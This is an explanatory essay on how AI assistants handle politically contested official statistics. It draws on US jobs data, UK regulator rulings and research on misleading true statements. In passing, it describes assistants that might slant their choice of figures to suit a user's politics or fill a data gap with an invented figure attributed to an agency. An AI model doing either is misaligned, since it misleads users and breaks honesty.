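# How language models should present politically charged official statistics

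## Official statistics and the assistants that report them

Official statistics are figures that governments produce, or pay others to produce, under published professional standards. They include the unemployment rate, the inflation rate, counts of recorded crime and the size of the economy. For a long time most people got these figures from newspapers or politicians' speeches. Many now ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which runs on a language model (software that learns from large amounts of text to produce text). An assistant can quote every number correctly and still mislead its user, because a short answer has room for only a few of the numbers available. The assistant must therefore choose which to include, even when opposing parties quote the same statistics against each other. That choice raises old questions about statistics as well as new ones about AI.

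Suppose someone asked an assistant in early December 2026 whether the US economy was getting better.

An assistant could have supported a hopeful answer with good economic news. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, the lowest rate since January 2025. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs that month.

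An assistant could also use official statistics to give a gloomy summary. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The labor force, meaning everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by 1 million over the year. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that hourly pay rose 3.0% over 12 months, less than inflation at 3.7%. Consumer prices had also risen 22.0% over the five years ending in October (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*, 2026).

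All of these figures are genuine, and someone who read only one of the answers would have no reason to doubt it. Economists split in much the same way over the November jobs report, without disputing any of its numbers. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", reasoning that employers add few jobs when nearly everyone who wants one is already working. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak", because few industries were hiring and inflation was wiping out pay gains. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produced the report, used more neutral language, calling employment "essentially unchanged" and saying the unemployment rate had "changed little", according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026).

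### What makes a statistic official

An official statistic comes from a body that publishes its methods and release dates in advance and keeps to them even when the result is awkward. A number isn't official just because an official says it. The day before the jobs report, President Trump told a White House audience that the chair of the Federal Reserve had phoned to praise job numbers of a kind never seen before, but no statistical agency backed that remark.

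A gap in US price data shows what keeping to documented methods can involve. The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) could not collect October's prices. It still needed October values to calculate November's index. Its documented procedure is to use current prices of similar items or, if there are none, to carry the last collected price forward. For rents, the last collected figure dated from April, so the index showed no change in rent for October. BLS acknowledges that this method can understate inflation when prices are rising, but used it anyway. It explained in *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* that improvising a better estimate at the last minute could have looked like manipulation, and that such a large change of method would have required a public comment period.

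The word "official" describes how an agency arrived at a figure, but an official figure may not be the best possible estimate.

### Surveys and administrative records

Agencies get their data mainly from surveys of a sample of people or businesses and from administrative records, which are files the government builds up while doing other work, such as collecting taxes or paying benefits.

The American jobs figures come from a household survey and an employer survey. For the household survey, the Census Bureau contacts about 60,000 eligible households a month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and asks who worked and who looked for work. For the employer survey, BLS collects payroll data from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies that together account for roughly 26% of payroll jobs outside farming. The unemployment rate comes from the household survey and the monthly change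 in jobs comes from the employer survey, which is how unemployment and employment could both fall in the same report.

Surveys can collect information that administrative records don't contain. BLS counts people as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for work and had actively looked for it in the past four weeks (people who expect to be recalled from a layoff need not have looked). Contrary to a common belief, it doesn't matter whether they receive unemployment benefits. A count of benefit claims would miss jobless people who never filed one.

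Surveys have sampling error, the uncertainty that arises because the agency asks only some of the population. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), its release for October, puts the margin for the monthly change in payroll jobs at about 122,000 either way, at 90% confidence. With that margin, a loss of 6,000 jobs is hard to tell from a gain, which explains the phrase "essentially unchanged".

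Administrative records have little sampling error because they are meant to cover everybody in a program, but they arrive late and contain only the information the program needed. Once a year, BLS checks its employer survey against nearly complete job counts from unemployment insurance tax records and corrects the survey to match. Over the past ten years the average correction, ignoring its direction, was 0.2% of total employment. That is some 300,000 jobs on payrolls of roughly 160 million, more than six times the average monthly gain of 48,000 in the year before October 2026.

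### Counts, rates and seasonal adjustment

Four terms recur in almost any argument over these figures.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count | How many people or things fall into a category | 7.1 million Americans were unemployed in October 2026 |
| Rate | A count as a share of a larger group, or a change over a stated period | Those 7.1 million were 4.1% of a labor force of 170.7 million |
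| Percentage point | The unit for the difference between two percentages | Unemployment went from 4.1% to 4.0% in November, a fall of 0.1 percentage point |
| Seasonal adjustment | A correction that removes swings recurring at the same time each year | October's unemployment rate was 3.9% before adjustment and 4.1% after it |

A rate can change because the total it is calculated from changed. The unemployment rate, for example, can fall without anyone finding a job, because people who stop looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed or as part of the labor force. In November the labor force shrank by about 178,000.

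Changes in a percentage are easy to misreport. The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4% and then raised the estimate to 4.3%. That is an increase of 0.9 percentage points, or about 26%, which sounds much larger. Writing "up 0.9%" would be wrong. The 4.3% is also an annual rate, meaning how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Output rose by about 1.1% during the quarter.

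Without seasonal adjustment, some ordinary events would look like disasters. Payroll employment in education, for example, drops by about 20% at the end of every spring term. The common mistake is to compare an adjusted figure with an unadjusted one. Someone who compared September's adjusted unemployment rate, 4.2%, with October's unadjusted rate, 3.9%, would report a fall three times as large as the fall in either series.

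### Why some figures become politically charged

Few official statistics cause controversy, and those that do are the ones voters use to judge a government. According to *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (Cameron, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 largely because of inflation and the cost of living. When the jobs report came out a month later, the Democratic congressman Steny Hoyer cited the 6,000 lost jobs and the lag in wages to dispute the White House's claim that the economy was "roaring".

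High stakes matter more because a question about official statistics usually has several possible numbers for an answer, and a competent statistician could defend any of them. For October 2026, a single BLS release reported 463,000 more people in work, based on the household survey, and 165,000 more jobs, based on the employer survey. These are different measures. A measure is the exact quantity a figure reports, including its definition and the population it covers. The household survey includes farm workers and the self-employed and counts each person once, while the employer survey leaves those groups out and counts a person with two jobs twice. The household figure is also much noisier, and BLS does not treat a monthly change in it as statistically significant until it reaches about 650,000. A government that wanted the larger number could have quoted it accurately, even though it was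 the less reliable of the two.

Misleading use of statistics means using an accurate figure to convey a claim that the wider statistics do not support. Choosing one defensible measure over another is not in itself misleading, but political arguments enter through that choice. The Tony Blair Institute's *Building a future ready evidence base in the UK* argues that they enter more easily where people have stopped trusting the statistical agencies, because partial or loaded numbers then fill the gap.

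### Three routes to a figure

In July 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, published an account of what happens to official figures when AI assistants report them. The OECD mainly argues that the quality of a statistic now depends on the whole chain between agency and reader, and that useful information is lost along the way, including the reference period (the dates a figure covers), footnotes about revisions, notes on method, and sometimes the agency's name. The account relies more on argument than measurement. The OECD says a growing share of people use assistants to get official statistics, but gives no number. Still, the losses it describes are easy to find in the figures from autumn 2026, and they depend on how the assistant got its number.

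An assistant may recall a figure from training. Training doesn't store statistics in a table; it adjusts a language model's internal settings until the model predicts text well. The model then tends to reproduce numbers that appeared often in that text. Training also stops at some date, while agencies keep revising earlier figures as fuller data or better methods arrive. BLS first put September 2026's job growth at 29,000, raised it to 60,000 in November, and cut it to 3,000 in December. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) gives the December figure and reports that October's gain was cut from 165,000 to 144,000. Training text that ended in mid-November would contain neither cut. Even later training text will probably contain the early numbers more often, since first estimates get most of the press coverage. In the closest experiment the OECD cites, researchers asked ChatGPT to assess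 217 retracted scientific articles, thirty times each, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. The OECD suggests only that the same may happen with superseded statistics, and the evidence seems to support no stronger claim.

Web retrieval, in which the assistant searches for pages and answers from what it finds, helps with the date problem but does not remove it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives growth of 3.4%. A search can return either this release or the later one, which is on the same website under a similar title and gives 4.3%.

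News articles can also lose detail from the official statistics. Rainey set pay growth of 3.0% in the year to November beside inflation of 3.7% over "roughly the same time period". The 3.7% covers the year to September, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026). An assistant that shortened Rainey's sentence to "prices rose 3.7% in the year to November" would be reporting a statistic that no agency had published. The broader point about pay probably still holds, because inflation had matched or outpaced wage growth for three months in a row, according to Brown's *Harsh new inflation reality* (2026). Assistants that retrieve news articles also pick up the newsroom's wording. The jobs figure that BLS called "essentially unchanged" appeared in PBS News under the headline *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

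The remaining route is a structured query, a request to an agency's own database for one named series, place and period. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking assistants to outside data. The World Bank's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) for AI-centric Data Dissemination* gives an example in which a user asks for Nigeria's economic growth in 2020. The assistant sends the database the codes for the indicator and the country, along with the year. The database returns the value with a description of it and its source. National data are becoming available this way too. The Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *PX-Web General Statistics MCP Server* gives assistants access to more than 1,000 official tables, some with data going back to 1920.

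This route loses the least, but it depends on the assistant requesting the right series and reading everything that comes back. For the October 2025 consumer price index, the BLS database shows a dash and a footnote about the shutdown, and it omits percentage changes that depend on the missing value, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS handling of missing data* explains. No official 12-month inflation rate therefore exists for October 2026. A careless assistant could fill the gap with a plausible number and attribute it to the agency. It should instead report the gap and label any estimate as its own. *Statistics Canada MCP Server*, a connector to Canadian data, warns users that models may fabricate figures even when they have access to the database.

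### Whom an assistant is answering

When politicians quote statistics, their listeners know which side they are on, and an opponent usually replies within a day, as Hoyer did. A journalist writes a single article for all readers, under a byline, and has space to show a disagreement. Rainey, for example, quoted four economists, the president and a Democrat. BLS publishes its results all at once, with pages of tables and technical notes, and does not try to settle whether the economy is getting better.

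People of every political view put that question to an assistant, one at a time, and often want an answer in three sentences. Some ask why the economy is so strong and others why it is so weak. If each receives only the half of the evidence that fits the question, neither will find out what the other was told, and no opponent is present to object. A slant in an assistant's choice of figures is harder to see than a newspaper's, which is visible to anyone who buys the paper, because the assistant's answers are spread across private conversations. The slant may also be unintended. The OECD similarly says that AI systems are not neutral conduits, and that what a model highlights, simplifies or leaves out follows from its training rather than from an explicit decision.

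Unlike someone reading a headline, a user can ask an assistant which months a figure covers or who produced it, and may well get a good reply. But the user has to think of asking, and the OECD notes that the name of the agency behind the figure may not appear unless the user asks.

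## When a correct figure gives a false picture

People who call a statistic misleading may mean that the number is wrong, that it is right but gives a false impression, or that they reject the conclusion someone drew from it. An assistant should respond differently to each complaint.

A wrong number needs correcting. Pat McFadden, the British work and pensions secretary, wrongly claimed that the employment rate was higher than in all but one of the Conservatives' 14 years in power, and later corrected the comparison, according to Full Fact's *Work and pensions secretary corrects comparison of Labour and Conservative records* (2026).

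A true number used misleadingly is harder to catch than a false one. In November 2025 the Conservative Party posted a bar chart showing 221,409 new homes in 2023/24, under the Conservatives, and 208,600 in 2024/25, under Labour. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Annual review of casework 2025/26* (2026) confirms both numbers but calls the chart misleading. The vertical axis did not start at zero, so one bar was about twice as high as the other, although the numbers differ by about 6%. The Conservatives also governed for three months of the year that the chart assigned to Labour.

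Sometimes people disagree about what a number means even though nobody has misused it, as when the two economists drew opposite conclusions from November's US jobs report. An assistant then has no error to correct, but it can explain both readings.

A few claims can't be sorted this way because nobody can check them. In April 2026 the UK health secretary, Wes Streeting, posted that almost 30 times as many patients had waited over two years for treatment in Scotland as in Wales. The Office for Statistics Regulation could not find a source for the comparison, and Scotland has no single dataset covering everyone who is waiting. An assistant should say that no comparable figure exists rather than call the claim false.

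### What a statement suggests

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how a true sentence can convey a false message. In his lecture "Logic and Conversation", he argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which means telling the truth, giving as much information as the conversation needs, staying on the subject and being clear. They use that assumption to infer things the speaker never said, which Grice called implicatures. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student seeking a philosophy job and mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance. Readers conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, because a teacher with anything better to say would have said it.

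Suppose a user asks whether the US economy is improving and the assistant replies only that unemployment is at its lowest since January 2025. The user will take this as a yes, though the assistant never said so, and will assume that no equally important figure points the other way.

A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. If the assistant added "but employers cut 6,000 jobs last month", its first sentence would still be true but would no longer imply "yes". Context can fix a misleading answer in this way, but the assistant has to withdraw a false one.

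The philosopher of language Jennifer Saul has written a book on the difference between lying and misleading. One of her examples is Bill Clinton's 1998 statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no sexual relationship", which was true only because the relationship had already ended. Saul was surprised to conclude that deliberately misleading people is just as bad as lying to them. That conclusion is hard to apply to a language model, which may mislead without anything resembling a purpose. Her work with the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), the UK's regulator of official statistics, is more useful here. She helped the OSR work out what "misleading" means and wrote the foreword to the first result, *Misleadingness* (2020).

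### How OSR changed its definition

OSR comments publicly when politicians and public bodies misuse statistics. It investigated 167 cases in the year to March 2026, and 40% of them were mainly about how statistics were used or misused. It has published three versions of its definition, all of which cover only questions "of significant public interest".

| Version | What makes a use of statistics misleading | Evidence for comparison |
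|---|---|---|
| 2020 | It is likely to give "a reasonable person" an unsupported belief | The "full" statistical evidence |
| 2021 | It is likely to give "audiences" an unsupported belief | The "relevant" statistical evidence |
| 2024 | It communicates an unsupported "descriptive statement" that is otherwise accurate | The "wider relevant" statistical evidence |

The wording never mentioned the speaker's intention, but intention was part of the method in 2020. OSR considered grading cases on a grid by the importance of the misstatement and the speaker's intention. A justice minister who got a growth figure wrong in passing on television would score low on both, but would score high on intention if a prepared speech on the courts left out crucial figures. OSR already saw a weakness in this approach, because it would have to infer intention from circumstances such as how often someone repeated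 a claim.

By 2021, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) had dropped the idea of judging whether someone intended to mislead. *Misleadingness* (2021) reports that the regulators and philosophers OSR consulted agreed that judgments about intention are difficult, subjective and likely to cause needless controversy. The UK's advertising regulator already judged advertisements by their likely effect on consumers. OSR still considers whether a claim was a one-off or part of a prepared speech, but only to decide how significant the case is.

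This change makes the definition much easier to apply to AI, because people can ask whether an answer misled someone without first settling whether a language model has intentions or whether its developer meant it to favor one party.

The 2021 version relied instead on what audiences would believe. Kyle Adams, a philosophy doctoral student whom the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) invited to test the definition, found two problems with that. Audiences differ in what they know. A physicist who says that a vacuum "sucks in" air won't mislead other physicists, who know that the surrounding pressure pushes the air in, but might mislead everyone else. Audiences also differ in what they value. The regulator's *What does OSR think about misleadingness?* gives the example of a statistic showing that offices with pink sticky notes have higher staff turnover. People who think turnover is bad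 conclude that offices should stop buying the notes, and people who think it is healthy conclude the opposite. Statistics can't show whether turnover is good or bad, so a regulator that policed both beliefs would be policing values.

OSR therefore limited itself to descriptive claims, which are about how things are, and left out normative ones, which are about how things should be. (The sticky-note example has a flaw of its own. OSR treats "pink sticky notes cause staff turnover" as the descriptive belief that both groups share, but a higher rate in some offices doesn't establish a cause. Overstated causation is on OSR's own 2021 list of eleven warning signs.)

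### "Debt is falling"

In a video on November 7, 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that "debt is falling". Two weeks later he told Parliament that "we have indeed reduced debt". The opposition MP Sarah Olney complained to the UK Statistics Authority. She quoted an economist at the Institute for Fiscal Studies who said that debt was rising in cash terms, after adjusting for inflation, and as a share of national income.

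Robert Chote, then the authority's chair, replied that whether such short claims are true often depends on how they are spelled out in full. "Debt" could mean any of three official measures, depending on whether it included public sector banks and the Bank of England, and each could be expressed in cash or as a share of GDP. "Falling" could refer to the latest month, a longer past period, the current year or a forecast. "Reduced" could mean that debt was lower than before, or that government policy had made it lower than it would otherwise have been. Together, these options give 48 possible claims.

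Sunak's office told the authority that it had meant a forecast by the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster. The forecaster expected debt excluding the Bank of England to fall as a share of GDP in the final year of its five-year forecast, which was 2028–29 by the time Sunak spoke in Parliament. The expected fall came mainly from changes in the forecaster's view of the economy. The government's own tax and spending decisions raised debt in cash terms in every year of the forecast.

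Chote (2023), in *Response from Sir Robert Chote to Sarah Olney MP*, concluded that the average person would have taken Sunak to mean that debt was already falling or that policy had lowered it, and that neither was the case. His conclusion that debt was not already falling seems slightly too firm, because his letter also notes that the broadest measure of debt fell as a share of GDP between June and September. But Sunak's office did not rely on that dip, and OSR later attributed the recent improvement to an upward revision to GDP, which means the ratio did not fall as a result of the government paying off debt.

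Chote also warned about relying on the "person in the street". Most people probably think of debt in cash, but its share of GDP gives a better idea of how easily tax revenue can cover the cost. Ordinary usage is a guide to what listeners will believe, but not to which measure suits the question, so a speaker who prefers the less familiar measure has to name it.

The same confusion had occurred earlier that year, when the chancellor tweeted that debt levels in 2027–28 "are reduced by £53.7 billion". *Response from Sir Robert Chote to Dame Angela Eagle MP* explains that the figure was the difference between two forecasts made four months apart. Debt can rise every year even when forecasts of it are lowered.

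### The "cleared" asylum backlog

In December 2022 Sunak promised to clear the backlog of asylum claims by the end of 2023. Migration Observatory's *The UK's Asylum Backlog* (2023) reports that the government later said it meant only applications lodged before June 28, 2022, the "legacy" backlog. There were 92,601 of these in November 2022. On January 2, 2024, Sunak posted that the government had done "exactly" what it promised.

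Officials had not yet made an initial decision on 4,537 legacy applications, but the government counted them as cleared. It did so because staff had reviewed them and found that they needed further checks, for example on the age of someone who claimed to be a child. The post also used "backlog" in a narrow sense that left out every application made since June 2022.

Chote (2024) focused on the word "cleared", which the average person would take to mean that no cases remained. He accepted that there might be a good argument for leaving difficult cases out of the target, but the government had not made it when it set the target. OSR's 2024 article focused on the word "backlog". On December 31, 2023, 98,345 applications, old and new, were awaiting an initial decision, more than twenty times the number of remaining legacy cases.

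Full Fact's *Has the asylum backlog been cleared?* gave separate verdicts on claims in Sunak's post and the government web page it linked to. It called the claim about the whole backlog misleading and said that the claim about the legacy backlog depended on the meaning of "cleared". It rated as correct the claim that the government had cleared over 112,000 cases with "a lower grant rate than last year". The rate had dropped from 76% to 67%, but a reader could wrongly apply the 67% to all 112,000 cases. It covers only the 77,019 decisions that settled a claim on its merits. The other 35,000 or so cases were withdrawn applications and administrative closures. Fact-checkers can't settle whether a lower grant rate is good news, because that is a question of values.

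### Testing the 2024 definition

Under its current definition of misleadingness, the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) is concerned when someone uses statistics on a question of significant public interest to communicate "a descriptive statement that the wider relevant statistical evidence would not support", although the statement is otherwise accurate. Some parts of this definition suit an assistant better than others.

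The public-interest clause doesn't suit an AI assistant. Adams argued that it describes when a regulator should step in, and that misleading a small audience is still misleading. OSR agreed but kept the wording. An assistant doesn't have a regulator's reason to limit which cases it examines, so it should take the same care over a minor local statistic as over a major national one.

The words "used to communicate" reflect OSR's view that a statistic alone, such as the 98,345, cannot mislead. This view would rarely excuse an assistant, because its figures nearly always answer a question. If a user asks whether the asylum backlog has gone and the assistant replies "4,537 legacy cases remained", the user will think the backlog has almost gone.

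Limiting the definition to descriptive statements works well for plain cases, but political language mixes description with approval. The White House's claim that the economy was "roaring" implies something about growth and jobs and also expresses satisfaction. Statistics can test only the implication, so an assistant can check that part and not comment on the rest. The definition still covers claims about causes, such as "Our policies reduced debt", which is politically loaded but still a claim about what happened.

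"Wider relevant statistical evidence" is the hardest clause to apply. OSR illustrates it with interest rates that fell from March to April but stayed higher than at the start of the year. It would be correct to say that rates fell from March to April, but saying "interest rates are falling" based on one month could be misleading, and calling them the lowest ever would be plainly wrong. If rates had also been far higher a year earlier, "falling" would start to look fair again, while the statement that names the two months would be safe either way. OSR says the wider evidence can include "anything relevant", which doesn't settle how far back to look, and the choice of starting date needs separate treatment.

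The last clause, on accuracy, separates misleading statements from false ones. Adams writes in *What do you do with a degree in philosophy?* that someone who makes up a completely wrong statistic has done more than mislead. The distinction is less clear in practice. "Debt is falling" was true on some of its 48 readings and false on others, so anyone who calls it accurate or inaccurate has already chosen a reading. Officials sometimes apply both labels to the same claim. In August 2026, according to Markson's *Stats watchdog* (2026), the UK Statistics Authority called government claims of a £270 billion "increase" in defense spending "incorrect and misleading".

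The definition also depends on an audience, because deciding what a statement communicates requires imagining someone reading it. OSR removed belief from the wording, but it appealed to "an ordinary understanding" of "cleared the backlog" when it found Sunak's asylum claim unsupported. OSR accepts this to some extent, and still uses a "reasonable person" when it forms and explains its judgments.

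### Experiments with true statements

Wording can change people's choices even when it leaves nothing out. Quattrone and Tversky (1988), in *Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice*, asked people to choose between two economic programs. One would bring 10% unemployment and 12% inflation, and the other 5% unemployment and 17% inflation. Given these figures, 64% chose the program with lower unemployment. Another group read that 90% or 95% of the work force would be employed, instead of the unemployment rates, and only 46% chose that program.

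A fall in unemployment from 10% to 5% is the same change as a rise in employment from 90% to 95%, since everyone in this example is either employed or unemployed. But the unemployment figure halves, while the employment figure barely changes. The choice of figure was enough to reverse which program the majority preferred, although the programs were imaginary and the participants had nothing at stake.

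OSR's definition wouldn't cover this case, because both descriptions are accurate and neither implies anything the evidence fails to support. Extra context wouldn't obviously help either, because no fact is missing. An assistant can use the same form whichever party the user seems to support, preferably the one the statistical agency publishes. If it spoke of unemployment to the government's critics and employment to its supporters, it would be slanting its answers even though no individual sentence was misleading.

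*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies deliberate deception through "paltering", the active use of true statements to create a false impression. In its example, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate. While negotiating with her, the recruiter mentions having received more than 100 résumés and interviewed the ten strongest applicants. Both numbers are true, but they suggest that several other people could take the job.

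The researchers ran two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation, with more than 1,750 participants. Negotiators who paltered did about as well as those who lied outright, and found their behavior easier to justify. Once the people they deceived learned the truth, they judged paltering and lying to be about equally unethical. They judged paltering more harshly when it answered a direct question than when the speaker volunteered the information.

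The paper's estimate of how common paltering is looks less reliable than its experiments on how people judge it. Time reported that more than half of the business executives surveyed in one study admitted to paltering. According to ScienceBlog, the evidence that paltering is common came from the second pilot. That is the only study in the paper for which co-authors say Francesca Gino helped collect the data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of the other four authors say Gino collected no data for the remaining studies, and the fourth doesn't know.

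Users who get a correct but misleading figure from an assistant are in much the same position as the people in these experiments who asked a direct question and got a true but misleading reply. An assistant with no wish to deceive isn't paltering, but its users may well react the same way when they find out they were misled, though the experiments did not test that.

### How much context to include

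When official figures mislead, missing context is a common reason. The Office for Statistics Regulation said in conference slides that since 2021 it had seen more cases of statistics misleading because they lacked context than because the figure was unpublished. An assistant needs a way to choose which caveats to include, because few people would read an answer with every caveat it could find.

OSR's 2020 paper gives an invented example about courts. A minister says that the average case took 3 weeks in 2010 and 10 weeks in 2019, and calls for reform. Both figures are correct, but the 2010 figure counted only time in court, while the 2019 figure also counted adjournments. Measured the same way, the average case took 9 weeks in 2010 and 10 in 2019. OSR asked whether the minister's claim fairly reflected the statistics, and whether a reasonable listener would form a different view after hearing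 the correct information.

The second question gives a rule for assistants. **They should include context if leaving it out would change what a reasonable reader concludes from the figure, and leave out the rest.** Context that passes this test is material. Only descriptive conclusions count, for the reason OSR gave in 2024: an assistant shouldn't select facts according to whether they would change someone's values or vote. The reasonable reader can be the person Chote describes, who is interested in the subject but has little specialist knowledge.

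Two British cases show the kind of omitted fact that changes what people conclude. In 2024 the chancellor claimed that Scotland was the only part of the UK raising taxes. Scotland had introduced a new tax rate that made people earning over £75,000 pay more. But as Chote (2024) pointed out in *Letter from Sir Robert Chote to Sarah Olney MP*, the claim left out frozen tax thresholds in the rest of the country. Freezing thresholds raises tax bills as pay rises, so a reader who knew about the freeze would no longer believe the word "only". In the other case, a GB News program compared health outcomes for vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The agency behind the data had warned that the two groups differed in risk, behavior and testing, and that the raw figures could not show how well vaccines worked. Without that warning, viewers could easily mistake a difference between the groups for an effect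 of the vaccine. Humpherson recounts in *Whose line is it anyway?* that the High Court upheld the broadcasting regulator's right to intervene.

Many true and relevant facts fail the test. For example, Full Fact put the total asylum backlog at 98,599 on December 28, 2023, and OSR put it at 98,345 three days later. Learning of the difference wouldn't change anyone's mind about whether the backlog was gone.

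Suppose a user asks whether the British government cleared the asylum backlog in 2023 and wants a short answer. An assistant could write:

> No, 98,345 asylum applications were still awaiting an initial decision at the end of 2023. The government was referring to the roughly 92,600 applications made before June 28, 2022, and it had dealt with all but about 4,500 of them.

Without the first sentence, a reader might think that hardly anyone was still waiting, and without the second, they might conclude that the government had made up its claim or achieved very little. The answer omits why some cases were difficult. It also omits the grant rate and the number of withdrawn applications, which would matter if the user had asked how many people had received asylum. The same two sentences would work for a user who asked why the opposition kept denying that the backlog had gone, or whether Sunak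 had lied. In the second case, the assistant might add that the figures don't show what he intended.

The debt case is a harder test, since nobody can fit 48 readings into two sentences. But an assistant asked whether UK debt was falling in November 2023 doesn't need them all:

> Debt was rising in cash terms, although the broadest measure had dipped as a share of GDP between June and September. The prime minister was referring to a forecast that a narrower measure would fall as a share of GDP in 2028–29.

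Most of the remaining readings would give the user much the same picture. If the user had asked whether the government had reduced debt, the effect of its tax and spending decisions would have mattered, and the September dip would have mattered much less.

The rule requires only context that would change the conclusion. An assistant could always add more about a figure's history, its method or competing figures, and then more facts to balance those, but usually only a few would change the conclusion. If an answer still starts to fill up with qualifications, the assistant may do better to make a narrower claim, which needs less support. For example, "interest rates are falling" may need a year of data around it, while "interest rates fell from March to April" needs almost none.

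The objection still has some force in political arguments, because each side can name an omitted fact that it considers decisive. Adding one fact for each side would risk false balance, and adding whatever the user seems to want would be worse. The assistant has to judge what a reasonable reader would conclude from each fact, and it can't consider facts it hasn't found. OSR noted in 2020 that only large surveys, with tests before and after, could show what listeners infer from a statement, and that it couldn't run one for every case. AI developers could run such surveys for a sample of common questions, giving some readers the two-sentence answer and others a much fuller account, then comparing what the two groups believe.

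## What statistical agencies require of themselves

Statistical agencies regularly publish figures that please one party and embarrass another, and they need both parties to accept the numbers. Their rules for handling this are public. Many cover work that AI assistants don't do, such as running surveys, but others cover how to choose a figure, explain it and stay out of the political argument that follows.

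### The main codes

The most widely shared rules come from the United Nations. Its Statistical Commission adopted ten principles in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*. The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) says agencies must make statistics available "on an impartial basis", choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, and explain their sources and methods. The fourth principle also entitles them to comment on "erroneous interpretation and misuse of statistics", which gives government statisticians grounds to contradict a minister in public, something civil servants can rarely do.

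The European Statistics Code of Practice dates from 2005 and its current version from 2017, according to Statistics Austria's *European statistics code of practice*. It covers Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and the national agencies. A binding EU regulation supports the Code, according to *Regulation (EC) No 223/2009* by Poland's statistical office, GUS. In the regulation as amended by the European Union (2024), professional independence means agencies choose their definitions, methods and sources, and when and what they release, without pressure from governments, political groups or interest groups. Impartiality means they work neutrally and treat all users equally. Eurostat expects to revise the Code, and a panel at its anniversary event discussed how a new version could reflect AI, according to Eurostat's *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025).

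The main American rule on political comment grew out of a dispute over unemployment. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, critics attacked the Nixon administration in 1971 for how it publicly described new jobless figures. Congress began holding monthly hearings on the unemployment rate, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issued *Statistical Policy Directive 3*, which covers the most closely watched economic indicators. The 1985 version requires agencies to publish release dates in advance and to label figures as preliminary or revised. It also barred other executive-branch employees from commenting on a new figure for an hour, to keep the "policy-neutral release of data" separate from officials' interpretations. OMB cut the hour to thirty minutes in 2024.

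The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) *Statistical Policy Directive No. 1* (2014) gives statistical agencies four responsibilities. COSSA's *OMB Finalizes New Statistical Policy Directive* lists them as producing relevant and timely information, being credible and accurate, being objective, and keeping respondents' information confidential. The directive names 16 agencies and units that it applies to, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics, although more than 100 federal programs do some statistical work. OMB turned the four responsibilities into a formal regulation in October 2024.

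The newest of these texts is the third edition of the UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025). It has ten standards for the bodies that produce official statistics and three more for public bodies that quote them.

| Rules | Who has to follow them | What gives them force |
|---|---|---|
| UN Fundamental Principles | Nobody directly | A General Assembly resolution, which countries apply through their own laws |
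| European Code of Practice | Eurostat and national statistical authorities in the EU | Regulation 223/2009, which is binding law |
| US Directives 1 and 3 | Federal statistical agencies and, for the delay on comment, other executive-branch employees | OMB's authority over federal statistics |
| UK standards for official statistics | Bodies that produce official statistics | A 2007 act, under which accredited statistics must keep meeting the standards |
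| UK standards for public use | Public bodies, including their ministers and press officers | Public criticism by the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), and ministerial codes that tell ministers to be "mindful" of the Code |

None of these rules binds AI developers, though the UK Code is the most open to them. Anyone may apply its principles, and companies that produce data or analysis can also join a voluntary scheme and publish a statement of how they meet those principles.

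### Intelligent transparency

The UK standards for public use are the closest match to an assistant's job, because they govern people who quote statistics in speeches, press releases, interviews and social media posts. They are based on what OSR calls intelligent transparency, which means "proactively taking an open, clear and accessible approach" to using figures in public. OSR began promoting it in 2021, after the pandemic had made statistics much more common in public life. It issued guidance for statisticians in 2022 and added the idea to the Code in 2025.

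The first standard is equality of access, which means anyone should be able to see the figures behind a claim. Public bodies should use the latest and most reliable official statistics where they can. They should publish any other figures before or when they quote them, and do so separately from ministers' statements. If a minister quotes an unpublished figure, the department should publish the analysis behind it, ideally the same day and always within 72 hours.

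The second standard, supporting understanding, forbids cherry-picking figures, taking them out of context and presenting them as more certain than they are. Public bodies should name their sources, even on social media, and state the figures' main limitations. Under the third standard, press officers should follow the advice of professional analysts, and senior leaders, including ministers, should back the analysts' decisions.

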